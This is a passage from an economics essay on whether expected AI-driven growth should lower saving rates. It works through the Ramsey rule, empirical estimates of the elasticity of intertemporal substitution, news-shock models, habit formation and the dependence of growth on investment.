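With a final date, there is a best plan again, but it depends heavily on the date. With $1 million, a return of 12 percent, and the same η and δ, someone planning for a hundred years should consume about $7,700 of their $120,000 income in the first year, while someone planning for a thousand years should consume about $34. A person with a low η who expects AI to keep returns very high can conclude that they should save more than they do now, but they can't use the model to calculate how much more until they decide how far ahead to plan.

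When savers can also hold a good risky investment, the problem arises at a lower safe return. The economist Robert Merton studied how an investor with no final date should divide wealth between consumption, a safe asset and a risky one. *An elementary approach to the Merton problem* (Herdegen, Hobson and Jerome, 2020) gives the exact solution, in which access to the risky asset works like an increase in the safe return of λ²/(2η), where λ is the extra return on the risky asset divided by its standard deviation. Suppose the safe asset pays 4 percent and shares pay 6 percentage points more, with a standard deviation of 20 percent, so that λ is 0.3. For the saver with η at 0.8 and δ at 2 percent, access to shares is like raising the safe return from 4 to about 9.6 percent, just below the critical level. The share of wealth consumed each year falls from 1.5 to 0.1 percent. With η at 2, that share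 rises from 3 to 4.1 percent. Herdegen and colleagues also show that if η is below one and the formula for this share gives zero or less, the investor can make total well-being as large as they like.

Economists have usually ruled this out by assumption. Merton assumed a "sufficiently large" discount rate, and later authors worked out the exact minimum, according to *High risk aversion Merton's problem without transversality conditions* (2025). This solution is awkward for a utilitarian, because someone who believes on moral grounds that future well-being counts in full cannot raise δ to 2 percent just to obtain an answer.

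Tjalling Koopmans met a similar difficulty in the 1960s when he looked for the best growth path for an economy with no final date. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, he found that if the planner added up well-being per head, a best path existed at a discount rate of zero but not at any lower rate. If the planner counted every person in a growing population equally, without discounting, there was no best path. Shiell (2005), in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, explains why. A society can save for a splurge, and the longer it waits, the more people there will be to enjoy it, so it never stops waiting. This is the same endless postponement that a low η produces, but here population growth causes it. Koopmans concluded that ethical principles "need mathematical screening" to find out whether anyone can apply them.

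Changing the assumptions about well-being can also remove the problem. Ramsey avoided it by assuming that well-being has an upper limit, which it doesn't have when η is constant and below one. In *Optimal consumption under loss-averse multiplicative habit-formation preferences* (2024), people care about consumption relative to what they are used to. Consuming more today raises the standard they will judge later consumption by, which keeps total well-being finite without requiring a minimum δ.

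The assumption of a constant return is just as open to doubt. According to Johns Hopkins University, the model takes the interest rate as given. That is reasonable for a single saver, however rich they become, but if everyone with a low η saved nearly all of their income, their savings would fund so many machines and data centres that the return on the next one would probably fall.

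## Is the elasticity above or below one in fact?

η has two meanings. It can describe how people shift their own consumption over time, which researchers study by observing how savers and borrowers respond to changes in interest rates or taxes. It can also express an ethical judgement about how much less a unit of consumption matters when it goes to a richer person. A government weighing today's taxpayers against citizens fifty years from now needs the ethical judgement, which it cannot simply infer from how people manage their own savings.

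The η that describes how someone saves can be far from the η they would accept as an ethical judgement. Someone who keeps to nearly the same monthly budget whatever the interest rate behaves as if η were 10 or more. As an ethical judgement, an η of 10 means that a dollar matters 1,024 times as much to one person as to another who consumes twice as much. Hardly anyone believes that, and people with fixed budgets presumably don't either.

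### How people respond to a change in returns

Most behavioural studies follow a method Robert Hall used in 1988. They compare consumption growth with the real return people could expect on their savings. If consumption grows half a percentage point faster when the return is one point higher, the EIS is 0.5 and η is 2.

*Cross-Country Heterogeneity in Intertemporal Substitution* (Havranek, Horvath and colleagues, 2013) collects 2,735 estimates of the EIS from 169 published studies. The mean is 0.5 for all countries and 0.6 for the United States, and the US figure corresponds to an η of about 1.7. Among the six countries with more than 50 estimates each, the mean ranges from 0.1 for Sweden to 0.9 for Japan. Large differences between countries remain after controlling for 30 features of study design.

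These averages are probably too high. A negative EIS makes no sense in theory, so researchers who find one tend to suspect their method and try another. An estimate that is too high by the same amount looks like a real result, so they are more likely to report it. Havranek (2015) calculates that this selective reporting raises the mean estimate by about 0.5. After correction, estimates from national totals average zero, and those from individual asset holders average 0.3 to 0.4. Havranek concludes that models with an EIS above 0.8 conflict with most of the evidence.

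The studies also have a flaw that correcting for selection does not remove. Interest rates often change because of a recession or a boom, which also affects consumption directly. Several recent studies therefore look for changes in returns that are unrelated to the state of the economy.

British mortgages offer a way to estimate the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS), because banks charge a higher rate on the whole loan once it exceeds certain fractions of the home's value. On a house worth £200,000, a borrower who takes £162,000 instead of £160,000 crosses the 80 percent threshold and pays almost half a percentage point more, or about £800 a year. In *Estimating the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution Using Mortgage Notches*, Best, Cloyne and colleagues (2018) examined over 550,000 mortgages of people who were refinancing. These borrowers had already chosen their homes,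 so the size of their loans showed how much they wanted to spend now rather than later. Many stopped just below a threshold, but they did not cut their loans far enough to reach a much lower one. If the EIS were one, nobody in the simplest version of the model would borrow more than 70 percent of the home's value except exactly at a threshold. The actual loans fit an EIS of about 0.1, even after a correction for borrowers who don't notice the thresholds.

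Evidence from Norway's wealth tax also suggests an elasticity below one. In 2010 the tax authority began valuing homes with a formula that could assign quite different values to similar houses on either side of a district boundary. Some households therefore paid more wealth tax than their neighbours, which lowered their return on saving. A high EIS would have led them to save less, but *Wealth Taxation and Household Saving* (Ring 2024) finds that they saved more. Each extra krone of tax raised their yearly net financial saving by 3.76 kroner, mostly because they earned more, for example by retiring later. This fits an EIS between 0.06 and 0.12, and values above 0.5 fit badly. Ring's companion study of charitable giving estimates an EIS of 0.08.

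Cai (2025), in *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle*, estimates the EIS from the effects of sudden rises in the price of oil. After such a rise, American incomes, real interest rates and consumption all fell for a long time. Lower interest rates should have encouraged people to spend sooner, so the models can reproduce the fall in consumption only if people are reluctant to change when they spend. Two models in which households differ from one another give an EIS of 0.08 and 0.09. But when Cai required both models to match how much of a windfall real households spend, one estimate fell to 0.05 and the other rose to 0.80. Cai's low figures are therefore weaker evidence than the mortgage and wealth-tax studies, whose results vary less with the model.

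The main evidence for an η below one also comes from Norway. In 2004 the government announced a 28 percent tax on dividends that would begin in 2006. An owner who withdrew a krone from the firm after the tax began would have only 0.72 kroner to spend. The wealth effect gave owners a reason to spend less immediately, while the substitution effect gave them a reason to spend more before dividends were taxed. For someone who lives on the firm's profits, spending rises before the tax begins only if the EIS is above one.

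Holm, Jamilov and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution using Dividend Tax News*, compared owners who had been receiving dividends with owners who had not. The dividend recipients raised their spending by about 6 percent relative to the others in 2004, then reduced it by about 8 percent once the dividend tax applied. The 2026 version, *Tax News and Intertemporal Substitution*, estimates an EIS of 1.5.

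This result is less certain for two reasons. Owners who also earn wages may spend more on such news even if their EIS is somewhat below one, so the estimate depends on a model to adjust for wages. The spending data also include home refurbishment and appliances, which people can bring forward more easily than meals or holidays. Holm and colleagues argue that durable goods probably bias their estimate downwards, because owners whom the tax makes permanently poorer will want fewer durables.

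| Study | Whose behaviour | EIS | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Havranek and colleagues | Mean of US estimates, uncorrected | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Havranek | Asset holders, corrected | 0.3–0.4 | 2.5–3.3 |
| Best and colleagues | British mortgage borrowers | 0.1 | 10 |
| Ring | Norwegian homeowners | 0.06–0.12 | 8–17 |
| Cai | US consumers, main estimates | 0.08–0.09 | 11–12.5 |
| Holm and colleagues | Norwegian firm owners | 1.5 | 0.67 |

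Wealth might explain some of the disagreement. Poor households spend mostly on necessities, which they cannot easily postpone, and studies of rich people or asset holders find an EIS about 0.2 higher on average. Vissing-Jørgensen (2002), in *Limited Asset Market Participation and the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution*, estimates 0.3 to 0.4 for American stockholders and 0.8 to 1 for bondholders, with higher values for those who own more. But the Norwegian wealth tax falls on only about the richest 15 percent of taxpayers, so wealth alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.1 and 1.5. The size of the change may matter too. People can ignore a wealth tax of about 1 percent a year more easily than a well-publicised 28 percent tax. If people respond more strongly to large changes, the dividend study may be a better guide to what they would do if AI raised returns to 15 or 20 percent.

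The lowest estimates of the EIS are also hard to take literally. With an η of 10, the Ramsey rule requires a return of 20 percent a year for growth of 2 percent, or about 15.5 percent after allowing for Gollier's ordinary fluctuations, yet people have long lent at 1 to 3 percent. Habit, long-term commitments such as rent, or inattention may make people respond weakly to interest rates even if their marginal utility falls much more slowly as they consume more than an η of 10 implies. The mortgage and wealth-tax results are good evidence that most households behave as if η is above one, but poor evidence that it is near 10.

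### Separating risk from time

In the standard model, η sets both aversion to risk and reluctance to shift consumption over time, though these are different traits. Suppose one person knows she will consume 50 units in odd years and 150 in even years. Another person faces a coin toss that will fix his consumption at either 50 or 150 units a year for life. Ignoring impatience, the two prospects are equally good in the standard model. With η at 2, each is worth the same as a certain, steady 75 units a year.

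Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin published a way to separate the traits in 1989, and Philippe Weil proposed a similar one. Both use what economists call recursive preferences, in which the value of a plan today depends on its value next year.

1. The person replaces the uncertain future with a certain amount, M, that would be equally good. Risk aversion, γ, determines this amount: M = (E[V^(1−γ)])^(1/(1−γ)), where V is the value of the plan from next year on and E is the average over possible outcomes.
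2. The person combines M with this year's consumption, c. Only η matters here: the value today is [(1 − β)c^(1−η) + βM^(1−η)]^(1/(1−η)), where β is the weight on the future.

If γ equals η, this reduces to the standard model. In 2004, Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron popularized a very different combination, a γ of 10 and an EIS of 1.5. For someone with those preferences, the coin toss is worth only 54 units a year, but the alternating years are worth 91.

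Finance researchers wanted this freedom because one parameter cannot easily explain share prices. Investors demand much higher average returns on shares than on safe bonds, which suggests that they strongly dislike risk. In the standard model, strong dislike of risk requires a high η, which wrongly implies that share prices fall on good news about growth.

If an asset's payments grow at the same rate as consumption, g, its price is roughly its yearly payment divided by r − g, ignoring risk. Under the Ramsey rule, r − g equals δ + (η − 1)g. Suppose δ is 2 percent and expected growth rises from 2 to 3 percent. If η is 2, the price falls from 25 to 20 times the yearly payment, because the interest rate rises by more than the growth rate. If η is two thirds, the price rises from 75 to 100 times the yearly payment.

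Share prices usually rise on good news about long-run growth and fall when investors fear a disaster. Recursive preferences let a researcher set the EIS above one to reproduce these responses while still assuming strong risk aversion. Holm and colleagues cite work by Robert Barro and Xavier Gabaix in which prices fall when disasters become more likely only if the EIS is above one.

This evidence is indirect, since the modellers choose the EIS that makes their model fit the prices. In 1999, John Campbell and John Cochrane explained many of the same facts with a curvature parameter of 2 by assuming that people judge consumption against what they are used to. The direct evidence doesn't offer much of a check either, because only about 5 percent of the estimates that Havranek and colleagues collected separate the EIS from risk aversion. But because the two are distinct, we can't infer how people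 would respond to faster growth from their spending on insurance or their choices between gambles alone.

### How much less should a dollar count for the rich?

Utilitarians need to know how quickly gains in well-being shrink as people become richer. Happiness surveys are more direct evidence of this than interest rates are. Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2008), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, compared income with reported happiness in surveys from over 50 countries and estimated η at 1.26. At that value, doubling someone's income cuts the benefit of an extra dollar to about 42 percent of what it was. The estimate depends on a step from 5 to 6 on the happiness scale reflecting the same gain in well-being as a step from 8 to 9, and nobody knows whether it does.

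Experts on discounting give similar numbers. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed about 200 economists who had published on the subject. Their mean recommendation for η was 1.35 and the median was 1. Some of them reason from ethics and others from behaviour, so the average mixes views of what η should be with estimates of what it is.

The British government uses an η of 1. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance: discounting* multiplies it by expected growth of 2 percent, then adds 0.5 percent for pure time preference and 1 percent for the risk of catastrophe. The resulting discount rate is 3.5 percent for the first 30 years and lower after that. Several outside groups criticised this approach, and HM Treasury (2025) promised an independent review, whose conclusions it published on 30 June 2026. The Green Book Discount Rate Review gives the value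 of η then in use as 1.

The United States also briefly had an official value. In 2023 the federal budget office revised Circular A-4, its guidance on the costs and benefits of regulation. The revision set a discount rate of 2 percent. According to Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, it also recommended giving more weight to gains for poorer people. Those weights used an η of 1.4, so a dollar counted about 2.6 times as much for someone with half the income. The government rescinded the revision in January 2025, according to Cordes (2026), who was one of its peer reviewers. The 2003 version is back in force, with discount rates of 3 and 7 percent, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. Those rates come from market returns, and it sets no η.

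### Dasgupta's test

Another way to choose η is to work out what a given value would require people to do and ask whether that is acceptable. The economist Partha Dasgupta did this in the debate over the Stern Review, a 2006 report to the British government on the economics of climate change. The review set η at 1 and δ at 0.1 percent. Dasgupta applied these values to a simple economy in which capital always earns 4 percent and nothing else produces income. By the saving-rate formula for someone who lives on investments, people in this economy should save 97.5 percent of their income.

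People would live on a fortieth of their income so that consumption could grow by 3.9 percent a year. Consumption would take about 95 years to reach the initial level of income. Dasgupta considered this absurd. He had no great objection to the low δ, so he attributed the result to η and argued that η should be well above one. In the same economy, people should save about 49 percent of income if η is 2, and 32.5 percent if it is 3.

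Brad DeLong, an economist at Berkeley, replied that the test leaves out technological progress. In Dasgupta's economy, consumption can grow only if people save. If technology instead raises output by 3.9 percent a year and owners of capital receive a third of all income, the best saving rate is 32.5 percent, with η still at 1, δ at 0.1 percent and the return at 4 percent.

Capital earns 4 percent a year and receives a third of income, so the economy has capital worth about 8.3 years of income. Ignoring wear and tear on machines, keeping that stock growing by 3.9 percent a year takes 32.5 percent of each year's income.

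An η of 1 with technological progress therefore gives the same saving rate as an η of 3 without it. We cannot infer the right η from a saving rate that seems reasonable unless we also know where growth comes from. DeLong's reply is especially relevant to AI, because the argument for saving less rests on the assumption that much of the growth will happen regardless of how much people save.

The test still counts against a low η when the return stays high and growth depends on saving. A utilitarian could accept the result anyway, as Ramsey accepted that a family should save 60 percent of its income. But the case for saving 97.5 percent depends on being certain that a 4 percent return will last for generations and that the descendants will be alive to benefit.

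### Does η stay the same at ten times the income?

All of these estimates come from people with present-day incomes and goods. A tenfold rise in consumption cuts marginal utility to a hundredth only if η stays at 2 over that whole range, and it might not.

People can have enough of a good, and Alex Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* uses artificial light as an example. Lighting a home cost a day's wage in 1800, and by the 1990s the real price had fallen by a factor of 40,000, but nobody wanted 40,000 times as much light. If consumption as a whole has such a limit, each 1% rise in consumption reduces marginal utility by a larger percentage as people approach it. Suppose someone would have everything they want at $500,000 a year, and the value of an extra dollar falls in a straight line to zero at that point. Their η is then their consumption divided by the gap between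 it and $500,000. It is 0.11 at $50,000, 1 at $250,000 and 9 at $450,000.

Basic needs have the opposite effect. If someone needs $10,000 a year to get by, and η is 1 for consumption above that amount, their overall η is 2 at $20,000 but only 1.05 at $200,000. This would help explain why richer people seem more willing to shift consumption. On this view, growth would lower η from its present value, at least until people came close to having enough.

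Imas doubts that people will ever be fully satisfied, because they keep finding new things to want. Earlier generations could not imagine air conditioning or video games, and AI may bring treatments that extend life. Such new goods could keep an extra dollar valuable even to people who are very rich.

Nicholas Decker takes this further in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, a short argument published on the blog Marginal Revolution in January 2025. Decker distinguishes growth that provides more of the same goods from growth that provides better or entirely new ones. If televisions improve greatly but stay the same price, a dollar will buy more enjoyment later than it does now, which would be a reason to save more.

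Better versions of existing goods only sometimes make an extra dollar more valuable. Suppose everything doubles in quality at the same price, and people value one new unit as much as two old ones. An extra dollar then buys the equivalent of twice as many old units, but because people already have twice as much, each of those units adds only 2^(−η) times as much well-being as before. The value of a dollar therefore changes by a factor of 2^(1−η). It rises by 41 percent if η is 0.5, stays the same if η is 1, and halves if η is 2. Decker's conclusion about quality therefore requires an η below one, which most of the evidence does not support.

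New kinds of goods make a stronger case. Suppose people divide their spending equally among equally valued goods, and each extra unit of any one good adds less than the last. Marginal utility then depends on spending per good. If consumption and the number of goods both rise tenfold, spending per good stays the same, and an extra dollar is worth as much as it is today. If consumption rises tenfold but the number of goods only doubles, spending per good rises fivefold. With η at 2, marginal utility then falls to 4 percent of its present level, compared with 1 percent without new goods. With a fixed set of goods, an η of about 1.4 would produce the same fall.

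Chow and colleagues cite a 2023 model by Philip Trammell in which new goods keep marginal utility high forever, even as consumption grows without limit. They agree that expected growth would then give people no reason to save less. The same would be true if people cared only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's and AI enriched everyone equally. The effect on saving depends on whether AI lowers marginal utility, and fast growth does not guarantee that it will.

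Comparing rich and poor people today cannot settle whether η is above or below one, because the same goods are available to both. A person with ten times the average income in 2026 still cannot buy a cure for Alzheimer's disease. If AI makes such things available, estimates of η from today's incomes will overstate how far marginal utility falls as people get richer. If AI mostly makes existing goods cheaper, those estimates may understate the fall, because people may have little use for more of the same goods.

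### A defensible range

Values of η from 1 to 2 are the easiest to defend for ethical comparisons between people at different levels of wealth. The happiness estimate, the experts' mean and both governments' figures lie within that range, and GATE's 1.5 is a reasonable middle value. If η were 3 or more, a dollar would count at least eight times as much when given to someone with half the wealth, a much stronger judgement than most people seem willing to make.

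For predicting behaviour, η is probably 2 or higher for most households, but it is much less certain for people who own businesses or large portfolios. Values from about 0.7 to 3 all have some support for these owners, so economists cannot say with confidence whether they would consume more or less if AI raised the return on their savings.

A tenfold rise in incomes also widens the ethical range for η, mainly downwards, because new goods seem more likely than complete satiation. With growth of 10 percent and no pure time preference, even an effective η of 0.5 would require a return of 5 percent a year to justify saving. Ten-year TIPS paid 2.95 percent in early December 2026. If new goods kept marginal utility at its present level, any positive return would be enough.

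## Should a whole economy save less before the growth arrives, and after?

A person who expects to become rich can borrow and spend part of the money early, but the world as a whole has nobody to borrow from. It can consume more today only by producing more or by investing less of its output in machines and buildings, which would leave it with less capital when the growth arrives. The return on saving also depends on how much everyone saves, since a region's first power station is worth more than its hundredth. We therefore need a model of production to answer the question for a whole economy.

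Suppose technology improves at the same pace however much people save. Better technology then raises wages across the whole economy and, by making capital more productive, raises the return on saving at the same time.

### Before the growth arrives

A simple model economy has 300 units of goods today, which people can either consume or turn into capital. At one later date they produce A·k^α units, where k is capital, A is the level of technology and α is the share of output that goes to the owners of capital, here a third. Half of the capital survives production, and people consume it along with the output because there is no later date to save for. They weight well-being equally at both dates.

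Suppose people save 100 units and A is such that these produce 150. They later consume this output plus the 50 units of surviving capital, for a total of 200, the same as today. One more unit of capital would add half a unit of output (a third of the average output per unit of capital, 1.5) and leave half a unit of surviving capital. An extra unit saved therefore returns exactly one unit, and since people are equally rich at both dates, this plan is best at any η.

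Now they learn that A will be 1 percent higher than they thought.

1. Later output rises by 1 percent. Output makes up three quarters of later consumption, so consumption rises by 0.75 percent and its marginal utility falls by 0.75 × η percent.
2. Output makes up only half of what an extra unit of capital provides, so the return on saving rises by 0.5 percent.
3. People should save less if the fall in marginal utility is larger than the rise in the return, which is the case when η is above 0.5/0.75, or two thirds.

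In general, if a fraction s of the capital survives and each unit of capital produces x units of output, good news about A lowers saving when η is above α(x + s)/(αx + s). If no capital survives, the threshold is one, because better technology raises later consumption and the return by the same percentage. Surviving capital lowers the threshold because it makes up a larger share of what an extra machine provides than of total later consumption, so better technology raises the return by a smaller percentage than consumption.

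The threshold depends on how far apart the dates are. If capital loses 5 percent of its value each year, half of the value remains after about 14 years. If the economy's capital is also worth three years of output, each unit of capital would produce about 4.5 units in that time, which gives a threshold of 0.83. The threshold always lies between α and one, so if η is one or more, good news about future technology is a reason to save less while waiting for it.

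The next table shows the best plan if people learn that A will double.

| | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving without the news | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Saving with the news | 114 | 89 | 71 |
| Consumption today with the news | 186 | 211 | 229 |
| Later consumption with the news | 371 | 333 | 303 |

Even with η at 2, saving falls by less than a third. A single saver who expected that much extra income at an unchanged interest rate might stop saving. But when a whole economy saves less, capital becomes scarcer and each remaining unit earns more. At 71 units of saving, an extra unit returns about 1.76 units at the later date, so saving it is still worthwhile.

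### Research on news about productivity

Economists have studied this situation for decades to explain booms and recessions. They use the term "news shock" for information that changes forecasts of productivity but not productivity itself. According to a Richmond Fed brief, the basic mechanism is the wealth effect. Austan Goolsbee adds, in the Chicago Fed's summary of his argument, that share prices should rise in anticipation of the growth, which makes households feel richer and want to consume more.

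In the standard growth model, people also respond to good news by working less, because they expect to be richer and want more leisure. Output then falls just as they want to consume more, so investment has to fall. Jaimovich and Rebelo (2009), in *Can News about the Future Drive the Business Cycle?*, summarize this as "good news about tomorrow generates a recession today". They credit the result to several earlier researchers, including Paul Beaudry and Franck Portier, who showed that many versions of the model cannot produce a boom from good news. If people keep working the same hours and run their machines at the same rate, output does not change at first, and every extra unit of consumption means one unit less of investment, as in the two-date example.

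This was awkward because investment in the United States had boomed in the late 1990s, when expectations for new technology were high. Between 1995 and 2001, analysts' forecasts of long-run earnings growth for large American companies rose from about 11.5 to 17.7 percent a year. Over the two decades from 1985, those companies invested more when forecasts were high, but not when actual earnings were high. In what Jaimovich and Rebelo call one plausible reading of the data, the technology then disappointed, investment fell, and a recession followed.

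Beaudry and Portier built the first model in which good news causes an expansion. In their economy, people want durable and non-durable goods together, so if they expect to have more non-durable goods later, they start producing durable ones now. Jaimovich and Rebelo instead changed the standard model in three ways:

- firms can run their machines harder, at the cost of wearing them out sooner;
- firms lose money if they change the pace of investment abruptly, so they start early when they know they will need more capital;
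- people who become richer do not cut their working hours much in the short run.

The evidence cited for the assumption about working hours is a study of lottery winners, in which prizes of $15,000 a year for 20 years did not change how much people worked. With these changes, news that productivity will permanently rise by 1 percent in two quarters immediately raises consumption, investment, hours and output.

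These responses are best for the people in the model, so the result bears on what an economy should do as well as what it will do. If AI will need power stations and chip factories that take years to build, people have a good reason to start investing before the growth arrives. But in this model the extra investment comes from working more and using machines harder, not from consuming less. Good news therefore raises present consumption in this model, as it does in the standard one with the same η of 1, and their predictions differ only on investment.

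The historical data fit the standard model better at first. *Whither News Shocks?* estimates what happens after news that productivity will rise for several years. Typically, consumption rises, while investment, purchases of durable goods and hours worked fall at first and rise later.

The New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics (2026) describes aggressive AI investment spending that continued into the first quarter of 2026, with more to come. This spending does not contradict the two-date example, because the example assumes growth that arrives anyway, while companies are building data centres to bring about the growth they expect. Heavy investment in one industry is also compatible with lower saving in the economy as a whole. Higher consumption also has some theoretical support. The St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* treats optimism about AI as news that productivity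 will be much higher in a year, and finds that such optimism can push up prices.

### Once fast growth has begun

Liberty Street Economics says the critical question is whether AI will raise productive capacity once or make it grow faster permanently. The two-date example covers a single rise. If growth stays fast, people must keep adding capital to equip an economy that gets larger every year, which gives them a reason to save that the example leaves out.

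The best long-run saving rate follows from the Ramsey rule. Suppose the population is constant, technology makes output and consumption per person grow at rate g, and capital loses a fraction d of its value each year.

1. For capital to keep pace with output, people must invest g + d for each unit of capital they have. Part of this replaces worn-out capital and the rest adds to the stock.
2. By the Ramsey rule, capital has to earn δ + ηg after wear and tear, or δ + ηg + d before it.
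3. An extra unit of capital adds α times the average output per unit of capital. For that to equal δ + ηg + d, the capital stock must be worth α/(δ + ηg + d) years of output.
4. Multiplying the investment per unit of capital by the capital per unit of output gives the saving rate, α(g + d)/(δ + ηg + d).

The table uses an α of one third, a δ of 2 percent and a d of 5 percent. In the middle row, growth jumps from 2 to 10 percent without warning, and everyone then knows it will stay there.

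| Saving rate | η = 1 | η = 1.4 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth of 2% | 25.9% | 23.8% | 21.2% |
| Just after growth jumps to 10% | about 8% | about 3% | about −1% |
| Steady growth of 10% | 29.4% | 23.8% | 18.5% |

In the long run, faster growth raises the saving rate if η is 1, leaves it unchanged if η is 1.4 and lowers it if η is 2. When growth rises from 2 to 10 percent, the investment needed per unit of capital rises from 7 to 15 percent, a factor of 2.14. The return that capital must earn before depreciation also rises, so people want less capital per unit of output. If η is 1, that return rises from 9 to 17 percent, a factor of only 1.89, so the greater need for investment outweighs the drop in desired capital and the saving rate rises. If η is 2, the return rises from 11 to 27 percent, a factor of 2.45, and the saving rate falls.

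The threshold is 1 + δ/d, which is 1.4 here. It is above one because pure time preference is a fixed part of the required return. Growth does not change that part, so the required return rises by a smaller proportion than it otherwise would. If δ is zero, as Ramsey thought it should be, the threshold goes back to one. With δ at 0.5 percent it is 1.1. (The formula needs a δ + ηg above g. With δ at 2 percent and growth of 10 percent, that means an η above 0.8. Below that, postponing consumption always looks better and there is no best plan.)

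These rates count the replacement of old machines as saving. At 2 percent growth with η at 2, people spend about 15 percent of output on replacement and 6 percent on additional capital. At 10 percent growth, they spend 6 percent on replacement, because they own much less capital relative to output, and 12 percent on additional capital. Total saving therefore falls from about 21 to 18 percent of output, even though the share spent on additional capital doubles.

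The largest effect comes during the transition from slow to fast growth. With η at 1, the slow-growing economy owns capital worth 3.7 years of output, but the fast-growing one needs only 2 years' worth. When growth speeds up, people have far more capital than they want at the new, higher required return. The best response is to consume about a quarter more immediately, let part of the capital wear out, and wait for output to catch up. The saving rate takes about ten years to climb back to its old level of 25.9 percent, and then rises above it. If people learn of the change some years in advance, they should start consuming more then and run down some of the capital before growth speeds up.

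So a society should save little before and just after the acceleration, even when it should save more later on. How far saving should fall is much less certain than the direction. The model treats all capital as interchangeable, so a society with plenty of houses and offices needs fewer data centres. If fast growth depends on kinds of equipment that hardly exist yet, people should run down the old capital but build the new kind quickly, and total saving would fall by less. The calculation also assumes that everyone is certain the faster growth will last forever. If people cut their saving to 8 percent and growth then went back to 2 percent, they would have too little capital.

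### Do people save less when they expect growth?

If people plan ahead as these models assume, they should save more when they expect their incomes to fall and less when they expect them to rise. Campbell (1987), in *Does Saving Anticipate Declining Labor Income?*, tested this with American quarterly data from 1953 to 1984. People often know things about their own prospects that public data don't show, so total saving should predict falls in labour income at least as well as any forecast from those data. Campbell forecast changes in labour income and compared the forecasts with actual saving. Saving did help to predict income, and its ups and downs resembled those of the forecasts.

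The average level of saving was far from what the forecasts implied. Labour income grew over those three decades, so people who spread their expected income evenly over time would have consumed more than they earned, yet Americans saved. The evidence for planning ahead is therefore better for temporary changes in income than for steady growth, and the argument about AI concerns growth. Campbell and Clarida (1987) ran the same test in two more countries in *Household Saving and Permanent Income in Canada and the United Kingdom*. They could statistically reject the exact theory in both, but the correlation between saving and forecast income changes was extremely high.

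Many people probably do not plan this way. Campbell and Mankiw found that the data on consumption, income and interest rates look as if half of consumers spend whatever they currently earn, while the other half look ahead but hardly change when they spend in response to interest rates. If half of consumers wait for the money to arrive, a forecast of AI-driven growth will raise present consumption by much less than the models imply.

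The Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026) found that workers who worried about losing their jobs to AI were significantly more likely than other workers to expect their saving rate to fall, in both 2024 and 2025. In theory, they should save more. The researchers warn that these workers may already have been short of money, or expecting to be, and so unable to save. Trouble affording everyday purchases seems to have strengthened the link between worrying about AI and expecting to save less. The survey is therefore weak evidence about how people with money to spare respond to AI.

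Comparisons between countries fit the theory less well. Yi Wen of the St. Louis Fed explains that saving rates are higher in fast-growing countries, although they should be lower if people expect to be richer later. In 1994 Christopher Carroll and David Weil pointed to Japan and other East Asian economies, where saving rates rose after rapid growth began. *Saving and growth with habit formation* (Carroll, Overland and Weil, 1995) reports evidence that the effect runs largely from growth to saving rather than the reverse.

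They explain it by habit. If people judge their consumption partly against what they are used to, they raise it slowly when their incomes jump, and save the difference in the meantime. In a common version, well-being depends on c/h^φ, where c is consumption, h is the standard people are used to, and φ measures how much that standard matters, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). In steady growth the standard rises as fast as consumption, so extra consumption loses value more slowly than it would without habits. In the Ramsey rule, η − φ(η − 1) then replaces η. With η at 2 and φ at 0.75, this equals 1.25, below the threshold of 1.4. A rise in growth from 2 to 10 percent would increase the long-run saving rate from 24.6 to 25.6 percent. Without habits, the rate would fall from 21.2 to 18.5 percent.

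So habits can reverse the direction of the effect, but the increase is only one percentage point. Paxson (1995), in *Saving and Growth*, also found that habits imply very small effects, using household surveys from the United States, Britain, Taiwan and Thailand. Paxson also tested whether growth raises national saving by making young people, who are saving for retirement, richer than old people, who are spending their savings. Households in three of the four countries behaved roughly as that theory implies, but they saved too little for retirement to make much difference. Much of the link between growth and saving across countries remains unexplained.

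East Asia's experience may also be a poor guide to growth that doesn't depend on how much people save. Countries there needed factories and roads to catch up with richer ones, and these investments often earned high returns. Families with little access to credit could not spend their future income early, and many had to save for their own old age.

These findings undermine the assumption that people will save less without encouragement, so a government that thinks society should consume more ahead of AI-driven growth cannot assume that households have already started to. The findings cannot directly refute the utilitarian argument, because it concerns how much people should save, not how much they do.

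Habits could change the ethical conclusion as well as the forecast. If people who get used to a higher standard of living need more to be equally well off, then growth lowers marginal utility by less than the usual formula implies, and a utilitarian has less reason to favour the present. If people are just slow to change their spending, marginal utility falls as fast as the formula implies, and they are saving too much. Both cases would produce the same saving rates, so we cannot tell them apart from data on saving. Surveys that follow people's reported happiness for years after their incomes rise would be better evidence.

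## What if the growth itself depends on saving?

In the two-date economy, technology improved regardless of how much people saved. AI-driven growth may depend on saving, because chips, data centres, power plants and robots all have to be built. If people consume more because they expect AI to make them rich, they leave less output for building these things. They may then end up less rich than they expected, which would weaken the case for consuming more now.

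Suppose a society has 100 units of goods, each unit saved becomes four units later, and there is no other later income. Forecasters assume that people will save 50 units, so they predict later consumption of 200. If people think they will get those 200 units however much they save, and that any saving will add to them, their best plan with η at 2 is to consume all 100 units now, which leaves them with nothing later. With η at 1, they would consume 75 units now and expect 300 later, but they would get only 100.

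The mistake here is to assume that the 200 later units will arrive however much people save. People who know that every later unit comes from their own saving should consume 50 now if η is 1, and 67 if η is 2. In the second case they will have 133 units later, a third less than the forecast, but their total well-being will be higher than if they had saved 50, so a utilitarian would prefer the slower growth.

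The objection therefore doesn't change how much a dollar is worth to a rich person. It means that, at any η, the only growth that counts as a reason to consume more is growth that would happen even if people saved less. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would be enough to raise growth dramatically, while automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. A better algorithm can spread to existing computers at little cost, but building more machines takes investment at every step. The automation that most reliably produces very fast growth therefore also depends most on saving.

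### Growth of 11.7 percent or 2.2 percent

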